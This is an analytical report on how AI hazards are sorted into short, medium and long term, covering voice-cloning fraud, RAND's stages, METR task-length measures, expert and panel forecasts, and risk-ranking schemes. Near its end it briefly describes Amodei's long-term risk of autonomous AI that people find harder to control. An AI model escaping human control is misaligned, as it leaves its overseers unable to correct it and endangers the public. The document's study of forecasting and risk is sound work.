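# Matching AI Hazards to Time Horizons in Risk Assessment and Policy

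## What a time horizon means when the hazard comes from AI

Governments and risk assessors commonly sort the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) into short-term, medium-term and long-term. The label helps determine which office handles a danger, how soon it acts and how much it spends. Each label refers to a time horizon, the period within which people expect a hazard to cause harm. A hazard is something that could cause harm, such as an AI model able to break into company networks. A risk is a hazard combined with the likelihood and severity of the harm. Voice-copying software is the same hazard on a researcher's laptop as in a fraudsters' call centre, but the risk is far greater in the call centre.

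Voice-cloning fraud shows how hard it can be to pin down a time horizon. A fraudster uses recordings of someone to train software to say anything in that person's voice, then calls a relative and asks for money right away. Americans reported losing more than $5 million to these "distress scams" in 2025, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026), a trade-press account of the FBI's annual figures. Companies also lose money when fraudsters follow up a forged email with a call in the chief executive's voice.

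The arrival of voice-cloning fraud could be dated to when a model first copies a voice well enough to fool a relative, or to when criminals do this routinely. The FBI's figures bear on the second date. For 2025, its complaint centre reported on AI separately for the first time, with 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses across all kinds of AI-assisted fraud. The count is probably low, because it includes only cases where victims noticed the AI. Of the $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud, $632 million was in cases where victims mentioned AI, and nobody knows how much of the rest involved it.

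A third answer is the day the fraud changes ordinary life. That change may already be under way, since SecureWorld tells companies that a voice that sounds right no longer proves who is calling. How long the damage lasts is another question. The money leaves the account in an afternoon, but a general distrust of phone calls could last longer than the software that caused it.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

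RAND, an American policy research organisation, has a scheme that separates most of these answers. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report that language models largely drafted and RAND's researchers checked, distinguish three stages:

- **Capability existence:** a system with a given ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that developed it.
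- **Operational deployment:** people have built the ability into widely used products or working routines, but society at large shows little effect yet.
- **Onset of societal transformation:** the ability begins to move productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states by a measurable amount.

The stages were designed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), taken to mean AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They also fit narrower hazards, provided "deployment" includes unannounced use by criminals.

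The gaps between stages can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same lag for AI, because software spreads through the cloud almost at once (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch) and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment.

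Distinguishing the stages resolves some disagreements about timing. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because the first is predicting when a capability will arrive and the second when it will transform the economy. Other disagreements remain, since Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing.

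A hazard's arrival date is the uncertain date at which it first becomes able to cause the harm in question, and the stage that sets this date depends on the harm. A model that gives real help to someone making a pathogen could do terrible damage with a single user, so its arrival date falls close to the first stage. Mass unemployment arrives much later because it requires thousands of employers to adopt the technology. Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction when they advise governments to base safety and security measures on capability, and say that labour and education policy can follow observed economic change.

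*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI-testing research organisation METR, uses "time horizon" in a different sense, to mean the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. METR times human experts on tasks drawn mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs an AI agent on the same tasks. It fits a curve relating the agent's success to the human time and finds the task length at which the success rate is 50%. For GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, that length was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

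The figure describes how hard a task the model can manage. It is not a date, nor is it the time the model spends working, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. "Task length measure" would be a less confusing name. Forecasters use the figure as evidence about arrival dates, which is presumably why people confuse the two senses of "time horizon".

The time horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated time horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Measurement problems have persisted with newer models. In a November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues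 at METR describe the abilities that matter for AI research as rising fast and "getting harder to measure".

### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

RAND's three stages all mark beginnings and leave out how long an effect lasts, which matters when people call hazards "near-term" or "long-term". In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) reviewed how AI researchers used the two terms and found four different things mixed together.

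The first is capability, or whether the concern is with today's AI systems or much more advanced ones. Impact is whether to look at immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future. Certainty is whether researchers understand a problem fairly well or it is still speculative, and extremity is whether to consider harms of every size or focus on very large ones. All four are matters of degree. Only capability and impact have to do with time. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the other two are better understood as people's motives for choosing what to work on.

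Their evidence is a close reading of a few published definitions, not a survey of the field, but the inconsistency is easy to see once they point it out. A 2017 guide to AI policy careers by Miles Brundage defined near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today" and long-term issues as those that arise only, or mostly, once AI is much more advanced. The first definition depends on when an issue arises and the second on how advanced the technology is, so an issue can easily meet both.

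Software that scores prisoners for parole is a near-term hazard in both capability and certainty, because the technology is old and simple by current standards and journalists documented racial bias in such scores in 2016. But a person wrongly kept in prison loses years of earnings and family life, and a later system that learns from those records may repeat the pattern. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from current algorithms could have very long-lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality, though they do not measure the effect. A justice ministry that classes the problem as "near-term" is unlikely to measure it either, because it will adjust the score and consider the problem solved without assigning anyone to follow the affected families over the next twenty years.

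This hazard is gradual, meaning that its harm builds up over years and no single event marks its arrival. Calling it "near-term" is accurate for the software but badly wrong for the harm.

The mixing also misleads in the other direction. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superhuman AI was no threat to humanity's existence, and cited a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose argument Etzioni was attacking, had never assumed it was coming soon. Etzioni had treated a distant arrival date as evidence of a small danger. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the real disagreement was over how important and feasible it was to work on the problem at that time.

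The medium term gets the least attention when horizons are split into near-term and long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that thinking in two categories has led researchers to neglect effects that are neither immediate nor very distant, and they give 5 to 10 years as an example of the medium term. An undated University of Cambridge essay, *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, uses a range of 5 to 15 years. Even people who agree that the medium term needs more attention define its length differently, which is a good reason to state a horizon in years.

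### How the field split, and a proposal to work around it

The two words came to refer to two groups of people. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI far more capable than humans could threaten humanity's survival. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared such worries to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Other critics were more concerned with biased algorithms and the loss of privacy, and the two sides were soon arguing over whether long-term warnings distract from present harms. By 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk, was calling them "presentists" and "futurists". A year later Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described two seemingly separate communities and called for bridges between them.

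Prunkl and Whittlestone trace much of the division to a tension between certainty and extremity. Researchers tend to understand least the problems that might do the most damage, so someone who insists on solid evidence will reach different conclusions from someone who insists on high stakes, even if they agree on when every problem will arise. Moral views also matter, such as whether people alive today have a stronger claim than people not yet born.

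The separation has lasted. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety, roughly the long-term camp, or AI ethics, roughly the near-term one. This is strong evidence that the fields are separate but weaker evidence that they disagree about time horizons, because specialists in most fields write mainly with each other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which draws on 3,555 papers, maps which risks and remedies the two fields share and which they don't, and identifies research problems they could work on together.

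In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a way to cooperate without first settling the argument. They borrowed the "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where it means an agreement on what to do among people who disagree about why. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of their examples. They argue that such an agreement makes sense when the dispute looks unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. Rules against AI-made disinformation would qualify, because one side wants to protect public debate now and the other wants a society that can still reason together when more powerful systems come. They also list controls on military AI and norms for publishing research that others could misuse.

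Stix and Maas support the case for unity with three historical examples. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to set common standards for work on recombinant DNA, a conference now widely regarded as a landmark. Scientists who agreed on concrete goals helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Nanotechnology researchers argued publicly in the early 2000s, and Stix and Maas think they missed a chance to shape policy as a result. These hand-picked cases cannot show that unity caused the successes, and Stix and Maas claim only that fragmentation "may have contributed" to the failure.

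They acknowledge that an agreement of this kind is a stopgap, and that it may cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. It can also be reduced to a phrase like "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. Their worry most relevant to time horizons is that nobody can tell in advance where the agreement will break down. It seems likely to break down over timing, since two groups can back the same disinformation law and then disagree over whether it should lapse after the next election or stay in force for thirty years.

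### The size of a response and its timing

Disputes about AI policy are usually about whether a government is doing too much or too little. *Understanding policy over- and underreactions in times of crisis* (Maor, 2018) defines an over-reaction as a policy that imposes costs without offsetting benefits, and an under-reaction as one that yields less net benefit than another available policy would have. For hazards that may or may not materialise, an over-reaction is a response whose costs exceed the harm it can be expected to prevent, and an under-reaction is a response that is missing, too weak or too late when a stronger one would have been worth its cost. Because the comparison is with expected harm, a precaution can be sensible even if the hazard never materialises, as fire insurance is for a house that never burns down.

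A response of the right size can also come at the wrong time. Suppose banks could add a second identity check for telephone transfers (the numbers are invented). The check costs them $2 million a month and, once cloned voices are common, prevents $5 million of fraud a month, a net benefit of $3 million. Its lead time, the time between deciding on a response and having it work, is 18 months. If the banks decide on the day the fraud becomes common, the country forgoes $3 million a month for 18 months, or $54 million. If they have the check running three years before there is any fraud to stop, they spend $72 million without preventing any, and the check must then run for two years once the fraud is common to recover that money.

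Errors in the size of a policy response are often easier to repair than errors in its timing, because a legislature can trim a budget later but cannot go back and start 18 months earlier. Maor points out that governments sometimes go too far on purpose, and gives the 2008 financial crisis as an example. The US Congress set aside $700 billion for the banks, then cut the sum to $475 billion once the economy had steadied.

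Lead time can change what people recommend even when they all accept the same forecast. In 2024, RAND ran exercises in which participants responded to the arrival of AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that the participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

The University of Cambridge essay uses the Collingridge dilemma to explain why we can't simply wait until a hazard is clear and then move fast. A technology's effects are hard to predict before it is well developed, and by the time they are apparent it is often too late to change them. The essay recommends concentrating on effects 5 to 15 years away, which are near enough to study through current trends but far enough off that they have not yet become entrenched. This is reasonable advice for a technology that develops at a steady pace, but for AI it depends heavily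 on when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including heads of leading AI companies, put AGI one to four years away. If those forecasters are right, the 5-to-15-year window opens only after the hazard has arrived.

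## Estimating when a hazard will arrive

Recent forecasts of when machines will match or outperform people at work range from 2027 to 2116. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about the technology. The rest arises because forecasters use different methods (polling researchers, extending a trend or testing the latest model) and predict different milestones.

### Asking researchers

In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and asked them much the same question in two ways. One version was about "high-level machine intelligence", when machines can do every task better than human workers. The other was about the full automation of labour, when machines can do every occupation better than human workers. The combined forecast, published in 2025, was a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

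The survey's dates for when machines could do every task and every occupation are 69 years apart, though they should be close together because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to deployment, arguing that full automation also requires the economy to adopt the machines. The questionnaire gives this explanation little support, because its instructions included the words "Think feasibility, not adoption", according to AI Impacts, the research project that runs the survey. Perhaps respondents think of writing code when they read "task" and of a surgeon when they read "occupation". A labour ministry quoting the survey could place the same hazard about 20 or about 90 years away, depending on which question it used.

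The form of the question also affects the estimate. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the probability at 10, 20 and 40 years. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each of 1,714 responses and averaged the curves to get a single date for high-level machine intelligence. The average crosses 50% in 2047.

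A later reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the two definitions and looked at the median expert instead. That expert gave full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A quarter of the experts gave it a 1% chance or less by 2048. So "researchers expect it by 2047" and "the typical researcher gives it a 20% chance by 2048" are both fair summaries of the same survey.

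Critics have also questioned whether the respondents are representative. Sarma and colleagues note that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field, while Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey leaned towards alarm. Either bias could plausibly make the forecast dates too early, but researchers' dates for specific milestones have recently proved too late.

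Dates also move a lot between surveys. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a poll in which the median respondent gave even odds for around 2040 to 2050, using an easier definition (machines able to do most human professions as well as a typical person). AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave 2060 for the harder definition, and its 2023 survey gave 2047. Between those two surveys, the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, from AI Impacts, reports the 2024 survey in the series under the headline "sooner than we thought". Sarma and colleagues mention an older finding, based on a limited dataset, that people tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked, and the 2023 survey's date of 2047, 24 years ahead, falls within that range.

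### Panels and prediction markets

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people at regular intervals, so its organisers can see who has changed their mind. It includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of forecasting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

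LEAP's demanding definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert date for AGI was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047.

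These dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, a condition that is easy to omit when quoting them. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Multiplying by this figure gives a rough chance of 40% by 2050, rising to 50% only around 2057 if the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065. The chance by 2039 is about 20%, which is substantial for something whose headline date is 25 years away.

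As a second condition, the question asks when more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists, since nobody can look up whether it does. The Forecasting Research Institute once misreported a forecast that used this kind of wording. Its first LEAP report gave 23% as the probability of a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030, but the average expert had predicted that 23% of panel members would choose that scenario as the closest match. The discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the post announcing the panel, records the correction. If everyone expects about a quarter of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, the chance of a majority choosing it could be very small.

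Prediction platforms such as Metaculus, where many people post forecasts and are scored for accuracy, react faster than surveys. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. But a platform needs a definition that someone can check, and such definitions tend to be easier to satisfy, so its dates may be earlier than a survey's even if the forecasters hold the same views. Distant dates are a further problem for real-money markets, because traders must lock up their stakes for decades.

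Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. It is not yet clear how far this skill extends to other kinds of question, including conditional ones, where the forecaster estimates how one event would change the odds of another. Most of the useful questions about AI hazards are conditional, partly because governments and companies may act to delay the hazards.

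### Extending trends and testing models

Researchers who extrapolate assume that a quantity they can measure will keep changing in the same way. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra modeled when developers could afford as much computing power as certain benchmarks derived from the human brain, and estimated a median arrival date for AGI of around 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that updating such models with newer data gives dates around 2030. They also point out that estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and that modest changes in these estimates can move the predicted date by decades.

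METR's measure uses task length rather than comparisons with the brain. The length of tasks that AI agents could complete with 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If that rate holds, agents could carry out week-long projects by the late 2020s. If a more recent acceleration holds, they could do so by late 2026 or early 2027. These forecasts are based on a particular set of tasks, mostly in software, and a system that can complete them would not necessarily be able to cause a given kind of damage. The measure can also become a poorer guide if developers optimise for it.

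In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) looked at a much wider range of work. Experienced workers evaluated AI performance more than 60,000 times on over 6,000 text-based tasks, drawn from the US government's classification of occupations. The researchers tested whether AI improves in "crashing waves", with sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks, or in "rising tides", with steady gains almost everywhere, and found mostly rising tides. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will complete most text-based tasks with a success rate of 88% to 97% by 2030, at a quality the researchers call minimally sufficient.

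Because the improvement is so smooth, these data give no obvious date for job loss. An employer who can accept a 70% success rate could have replaced some work in 2025, while one who needs 95% may have to wait until 2030 or later. Anyone estimating a date has to choose a success rate first, and the estimate depends a good deal on that choice.

Trends can also change. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded by bringing forward their forecasts for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without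 AI. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. In August the most bullish of the group had given even odds of its arriving before 2029. They acknowledge that they published in a hurry, but think it very unlikely that any errors would overturn the main conclusion. The wide range in METR's estimate seems a better reason for caution, since progress at 1.3 times the historical rate would be a much smaller change than progress at 3 times.

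Capability tests give the firmest dates, but usually for abilities that have already arrived. When a model passes a test, the ability arrived on or before that day. A failure shows less, because a more skilful user might have got a better result from the same model. Scores can also overstate a model's ability if the test questions appeared in its training data. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading tests often stop distinguishing between models within two years of release, and the broad real-world abilities that cause most concern may be hard to verify in a laboratory. For instance, answering written questions about virology is different from making a pathogen.

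### From a median date to a probability

A government planning its next two years needs to know how likely the hazard is to arrive in that time. A median arrival date doesn't give that probability. Two simple cases illustrate this, both with a median arrival ten years from now.

In the first case, the hazard has the same chance of arriving each year, provided it hasn't already arrived. A median of ten years means the hazard has a one-half chance of not arriving within ten years, so its chance of not arriving in any one year is the tenth root of one half, or about 93.3%. The yearly chance of arrival is therefore 6.7%. The probability of arrival within *t* years is 1 − (1/2)^(*t*/10), which is 13% for two years.

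In the second case, the arrival date follows a bell curve centred on ten years from now, with a standard deviation of two years. Two years from now is four standard deviations before the centre, so the probability of arrival by then is about 0.003%, or one in 30,000.

| Arrival within | Constant yearly rate | Bell curve, standard deviation two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 13% | 0.003% |
| 5 years | 29% | 0.6% |
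| 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| 15 years | 65% | 99.4% |
| 20 years | 75% | almost 100% |

Two forecasters with these beliefs would both answer "ten years", and a ministry would probably treat both answers the same way. But the first forecaster has good reason to want some protection in place now, while the second could wait for a while, depending on the lead time. They also differ about later periods. The first would assign a 35% probability to the hazard arriving within the University of Cambridge essay's period of 5 to 15 years, and the second would assign 99%.

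The forecasters should also react differently if the hazard doesn't arrive. After eight years without an arrival, the chance for the next two years is still 13% with a constant rate but has risen to 41% with the bell curve, so the forecaster using the bell curve should be more worried about the near future than at the start.

A constant rate is a reasonable first guess when arrival depends on a breakthrough that could come at any time, or on one malicious person deciding to act. A narrow bell curve suits a hazard that follows a well-measured trend, such as the falling price of a component. Experts' beliefs about AGI look closer to a constant rate. LEAP's conditional forecast puts a quarter of the probability within the first 13 years and half within 24. Scaled to a ten-year median, the forecast reaches a quarter at 5.4 years, compared with 4.2 years for the constant rate and 8.7 for the bell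 curve. When experts are this unsure, a median of 2050 is a poor reason to call AGI a distant prospect.

A forecast meant to guide policy therefore needs to include at least one early date, such as the year by which the hazard has a 10% chance of arriving, as well as the median date. Surveys often collect this early figure, but summaries tend to omit it.

### How recent forecasts turned out

Many short-range AI forecasts can already be checked against what happened, though forecasts for 2050 cannot. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd thinks a reader would have done pretty well by expecting what company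 leaders promised within six months to take 6 to 18 months instead.

Todd, a LEAP panel member, also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would answer 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. He expected faster progress than most, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. For three of his five formal forecasts, the result fell within his stated range. For the other two, he expected much slower progress than occurred.

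He gives two reasons. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also misread how test scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a move from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated the first as more like a move from 10% to 12%.

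The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. LEAP's experts had at least shown how unsure they were. In 2025, a quarter of them put the chance of this happening by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

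Forecasts of AI's effects on the economy were more accurate. Most forecasters expected 4% of work tasks to be AI-assisted by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. However, Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for frontier AI revenue may prove too high. Most people expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Across RAND's three stages, forecasts were far too slow for capability, somewhat too slow for deployment and about right for the transformation of society. The lack of a large effect so far was fairly easy to predict, though, so this is weak evidence that economic forecasts are generally better.

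Todd's method probably exaggerates slightly how slow the forecasts were. He wrote in October 2026, before many of the deadlines, when a forecast for December could already have proved too slow but not yet too fast. The forecasts also cover the same burst of progress, so a dozen misses in the same direction are much weaker evidence than a dozen independent tests. Still, these two problems don't easily explain why the misses on mathematics and programming were so large.

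In LEAP's eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast the longest task that any model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Almost all the progress that the panel had expected by the end of the year had happened with more than seven months left.

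The experts' figure is close to what the old trend predicts. If 1.5 hours doubles every seven months from 20 April, it reaches about 3.4 hours on 31 December. METR's seven-month rate is for 50% reliability, so the match may be partly luck. At that rate, AI would reach eight-hour tasks in September 2027, but the same experts gave 2030 as their median year, which suggests they expected the trend to slow considerably. Superforecasters said 2028, which is closer to the trend, and the public said 2037.

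### How forecasters respond to news

The LEAP result raises the more general question of how much people should change a forecast when news arrives, and whether that depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Economists have much better data on this than AI forecasters do. *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon* (Halperin and Mazlish, 2025) studies forecasts made up to ten years ahead by forecasters at banks, consultancies and other firms. The forecasts cover GDP growth, inflation, consumption and investment in 89 countries, in some cases going back to 1989.

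The test checks whether forecasters' errors could have been predicted from what they already knew, which shouldn't be possible if they made full use of it. Suppose they raise a growth forecast from 2% to 3%. If growth tends to come in above 3% after such revisions, they raised it too little, which Halperin and Mazlish call under-revision. If it tends to come in below 3%, they raised it too much, which is over-revision. The regression estimates how strongly the error (the outcome minus the forecast) is associated with the latest revision, controlling for the previous forecast. A positive coefficient on the revision means under-revision, and a negative one means over-revision.

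For the current year the coefficient was 0.16, which means forecasters revised too little. From two years on it was negative, which means they revised too much: −0.06 at two years, −0.10 at five years and −0.21 at six to ten years. At six to ten years, when forecasters raised their expectations by one standard deviation, the outcome fell short of the new forecast by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Halperin and Mazlish conclude that forecasters under-revise at horizons of one year or less and over-revise from two years on. The one-year estimate of 0.04 is too small to distinguish from zero, so the switch seems to happen at around one year.

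They also found that forecasts were too extreme at every horizon, with unusually high ones too high and unusually low ones too low. The errors were regular enough that correcting six-to-ten-year forecasts for both biases, using only information available at the time, cut the total squared error by 22%. The same correction cut the error of current-year forecasts by only 2%.

There are several reasons to hesitate before applying this to AI and advising governments to move faster on news about next year and discount news about the 2030s. The most important is that Halperin and Mazlish rescaled the data so that the average error in each series was zero. They did this to separate the response to news from a constant bias in one direction. For most of the years from 1981 to 2019, for example, forecasters expected American interest rates to rise higher than they did. Todd's scoring suggests that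 AI forecasters have also had a constant bias. A forecaster could revise too much after every new model and still underestimate progress on average, because their starting forecast was so far behind.

Economic growth also tends to return to a long-run average, so a boom this year is weak evidence about growth eight years from now. AI test scores have not shown this tendency. Economists can also check thousands of past forecasts against outcomes, whereas AGI will arrive at most once. Halperin and Mazlish excluded outcomes from 2020 onwards because of Covid, which is sensible for their purpose but removes the kind of shock that hazard planners worry about most.

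LEAP offers limited evidence of how AI forecasters revise long-range forecasts. It asked its panel members in 2025, and again nine months later, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards rank 7 and electricity 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small given nine months of unexpectedly fast progress, and they don't look much like over-revision, though the outcome won't be known until 2040.

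People often settle such questions with Amara's law, which holds that we overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It is attributed to Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting organisation. The law describes errors in the level of a forecast, while Halperin and Mazlish's finding, which can look like the reverse, describes errors in how forecasts respond to news. Both can be true, because forecasters who over-revise will cut their long-range forecasts too far after bad news and end up underestimating, as Amara's law predicts.

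The evidence for the saying is mostly remembered cases. Electricity is a good example, since factories waited decades for the productivity gains. But the saying doesn't define the short run or how to measure effect, so its defenders can usually find a reading that fits. If "effect" includes what AI can do, Todd's results count against the first half of the saying, because nearly everyone underestimated AI's abilities over 18 months. If it means the effect on GDP and jobs, most forecasters expected little and were right, which doesn't fit the saying either.

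## Schemes that sort AI hazards into short, medium and long term

Amara's law leaves "the short run" undefined, but officials who classify hazards by time horizon need a definition. Four recent schemes provide one in different ways. The World Economic Forum sorts hazards by calendar year. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, combined dates with what AI systems would be able to do. The UK government separates sudden emergencies from slow decline. A report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, sorts by urgency and consequences rather than dates. The same hazard can be classed as pressing in one scheme and distant in another, even when everyone agrees on when it will arrive.

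### Ranking by calendar year

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks the world's risks over three periods, based on a survey of people in government, business, academia and elsewhere. PreventionWeb's *Global risks report 2026* (2026), a summary on a United Nations website, labels these periods the immediate term (2026), the short-to-medium term (to 2028) and the long term (to 2036). "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 8th in the immediate term, 30th in the short-to-medium term and 5th in the long term.

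The rank for 2026 isn't directly comparable with those for 2028 and 2036, because the Forum used different measures. For 2026, it ranked risks by how many respondents picked each one as the single top risk. For 2028 and 2036, it ranked them by how severe respondents thought each would be. Read as a timeline, the ranks would describe a danger that is serious this year, nearly vanishes for two years and then returns as one of the worst in the world, which probably no respondent believed.

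Counting first choices and averaging severity scores can rank the same hazards in opposite orders. In an invented example, 100 people score hazards A and B from 1 to 7 for severity and name the hazard they think is the worst in the world. Four people name A and give it a 7, while the other 96 give it a 3. All 100 give B a 5, but nobody names it as the worst. A gets more first choices, four to none, but B has the higher average severity, 5 to 3.16.

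AI ranked 8th with 4% of respondents choosing it. Cyber insecurity and inequality ranked 9th and 10th with 3% each, so a small shift in opinion could have moved AI several places. AI's drop from 8th to 30th therefore doesn't establish that respondents expected less harm from it by 2028. Its rise from 30th to 5th is better evidence of a change in expected harm because both ranks are based on severity scores, and the Forum reports that AI's score rose more than most between the two periods.

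The World Economic Forum offers two explanations for the 30th place. Respondents may see AI's harms as still relatively distant, or as part of other risks on the list, such as misinformation (2nd over two years) or armed conflict (5th). A government has some time to prepare if the harms are distant, but none if they are already occurring as part of those other risks.

The ten-year ranking gives some reason to think that AI ranks low over two years mainly because respondents expect its harms later, not because they counted those harms under misinformation. Respondents who did so for 2028 would presumably have done the same for 2036, and misinformation still ranks 4th over ten years, yet AI climbs 25 places to just behind it. Double-counting doesn't easily explain that climb, though it may explain some of the low two-year rank.

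The gap between the second and third dates is also too wide for a technology that develops this fast. Someone who expects the worst harm in 2029 and someone who expects it in 2036 could both give AI a low score for 2028 and a high one for 2036. The Metaculus median for AGI, about 2033, falls inside that gap.

More generally, ranks don't show how likely or how large a harm is, and they depend heavily on who answers the survey. For example, *This Year's Most Urgent Business Risks* (Morris, 2026) reports that AI rose from 10th to 2nd in the insurer Allianz's ranking of business risks for 2026, partly because companies worry about who is liable for automated decisions. Someone comparing AI with war could give that concern very little weight, even if it matters a great deal to a company.

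Probabilities are easier to act on than a rank such as "30th". In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, assuming business as usual. Their examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The second threshold is much lower, since a series of cyberattacks could cause such losses without killing anyone. Even so, a finance ministry can weigh a 10% chance of losing $100 billion against the cost of preventing it.

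The World Economic Forum would probably accept much of this, since its managing director, Saadia Zahidi, writes in the preface that the report does not offer predictions. The ranks are a useful record of what worried people at the start of 2026, but a poor basis for deciding when to act.

### Mixing dates with capabilities

Amodei's scheme had a narrower purpose. He wanted a US Senate subcommittee to pay attention to a particular set of hazards. Amodei (2023), in his *Written Testimony* of 25 July, divided AI risks into three groups:

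- **Short-term:** risks that current systems pose or will pose imminently, including bias, loss of privacy, copyright disputes, factual errors and misinformation.
- **Medium-term:** risks "we will face in two to three years", when AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction, especially with biology.
- **Long-term:** risks related to "where AI is ultimately going", as systems gain autonomy and people find them harder to control, up to a possible threat to humanity as a whole.

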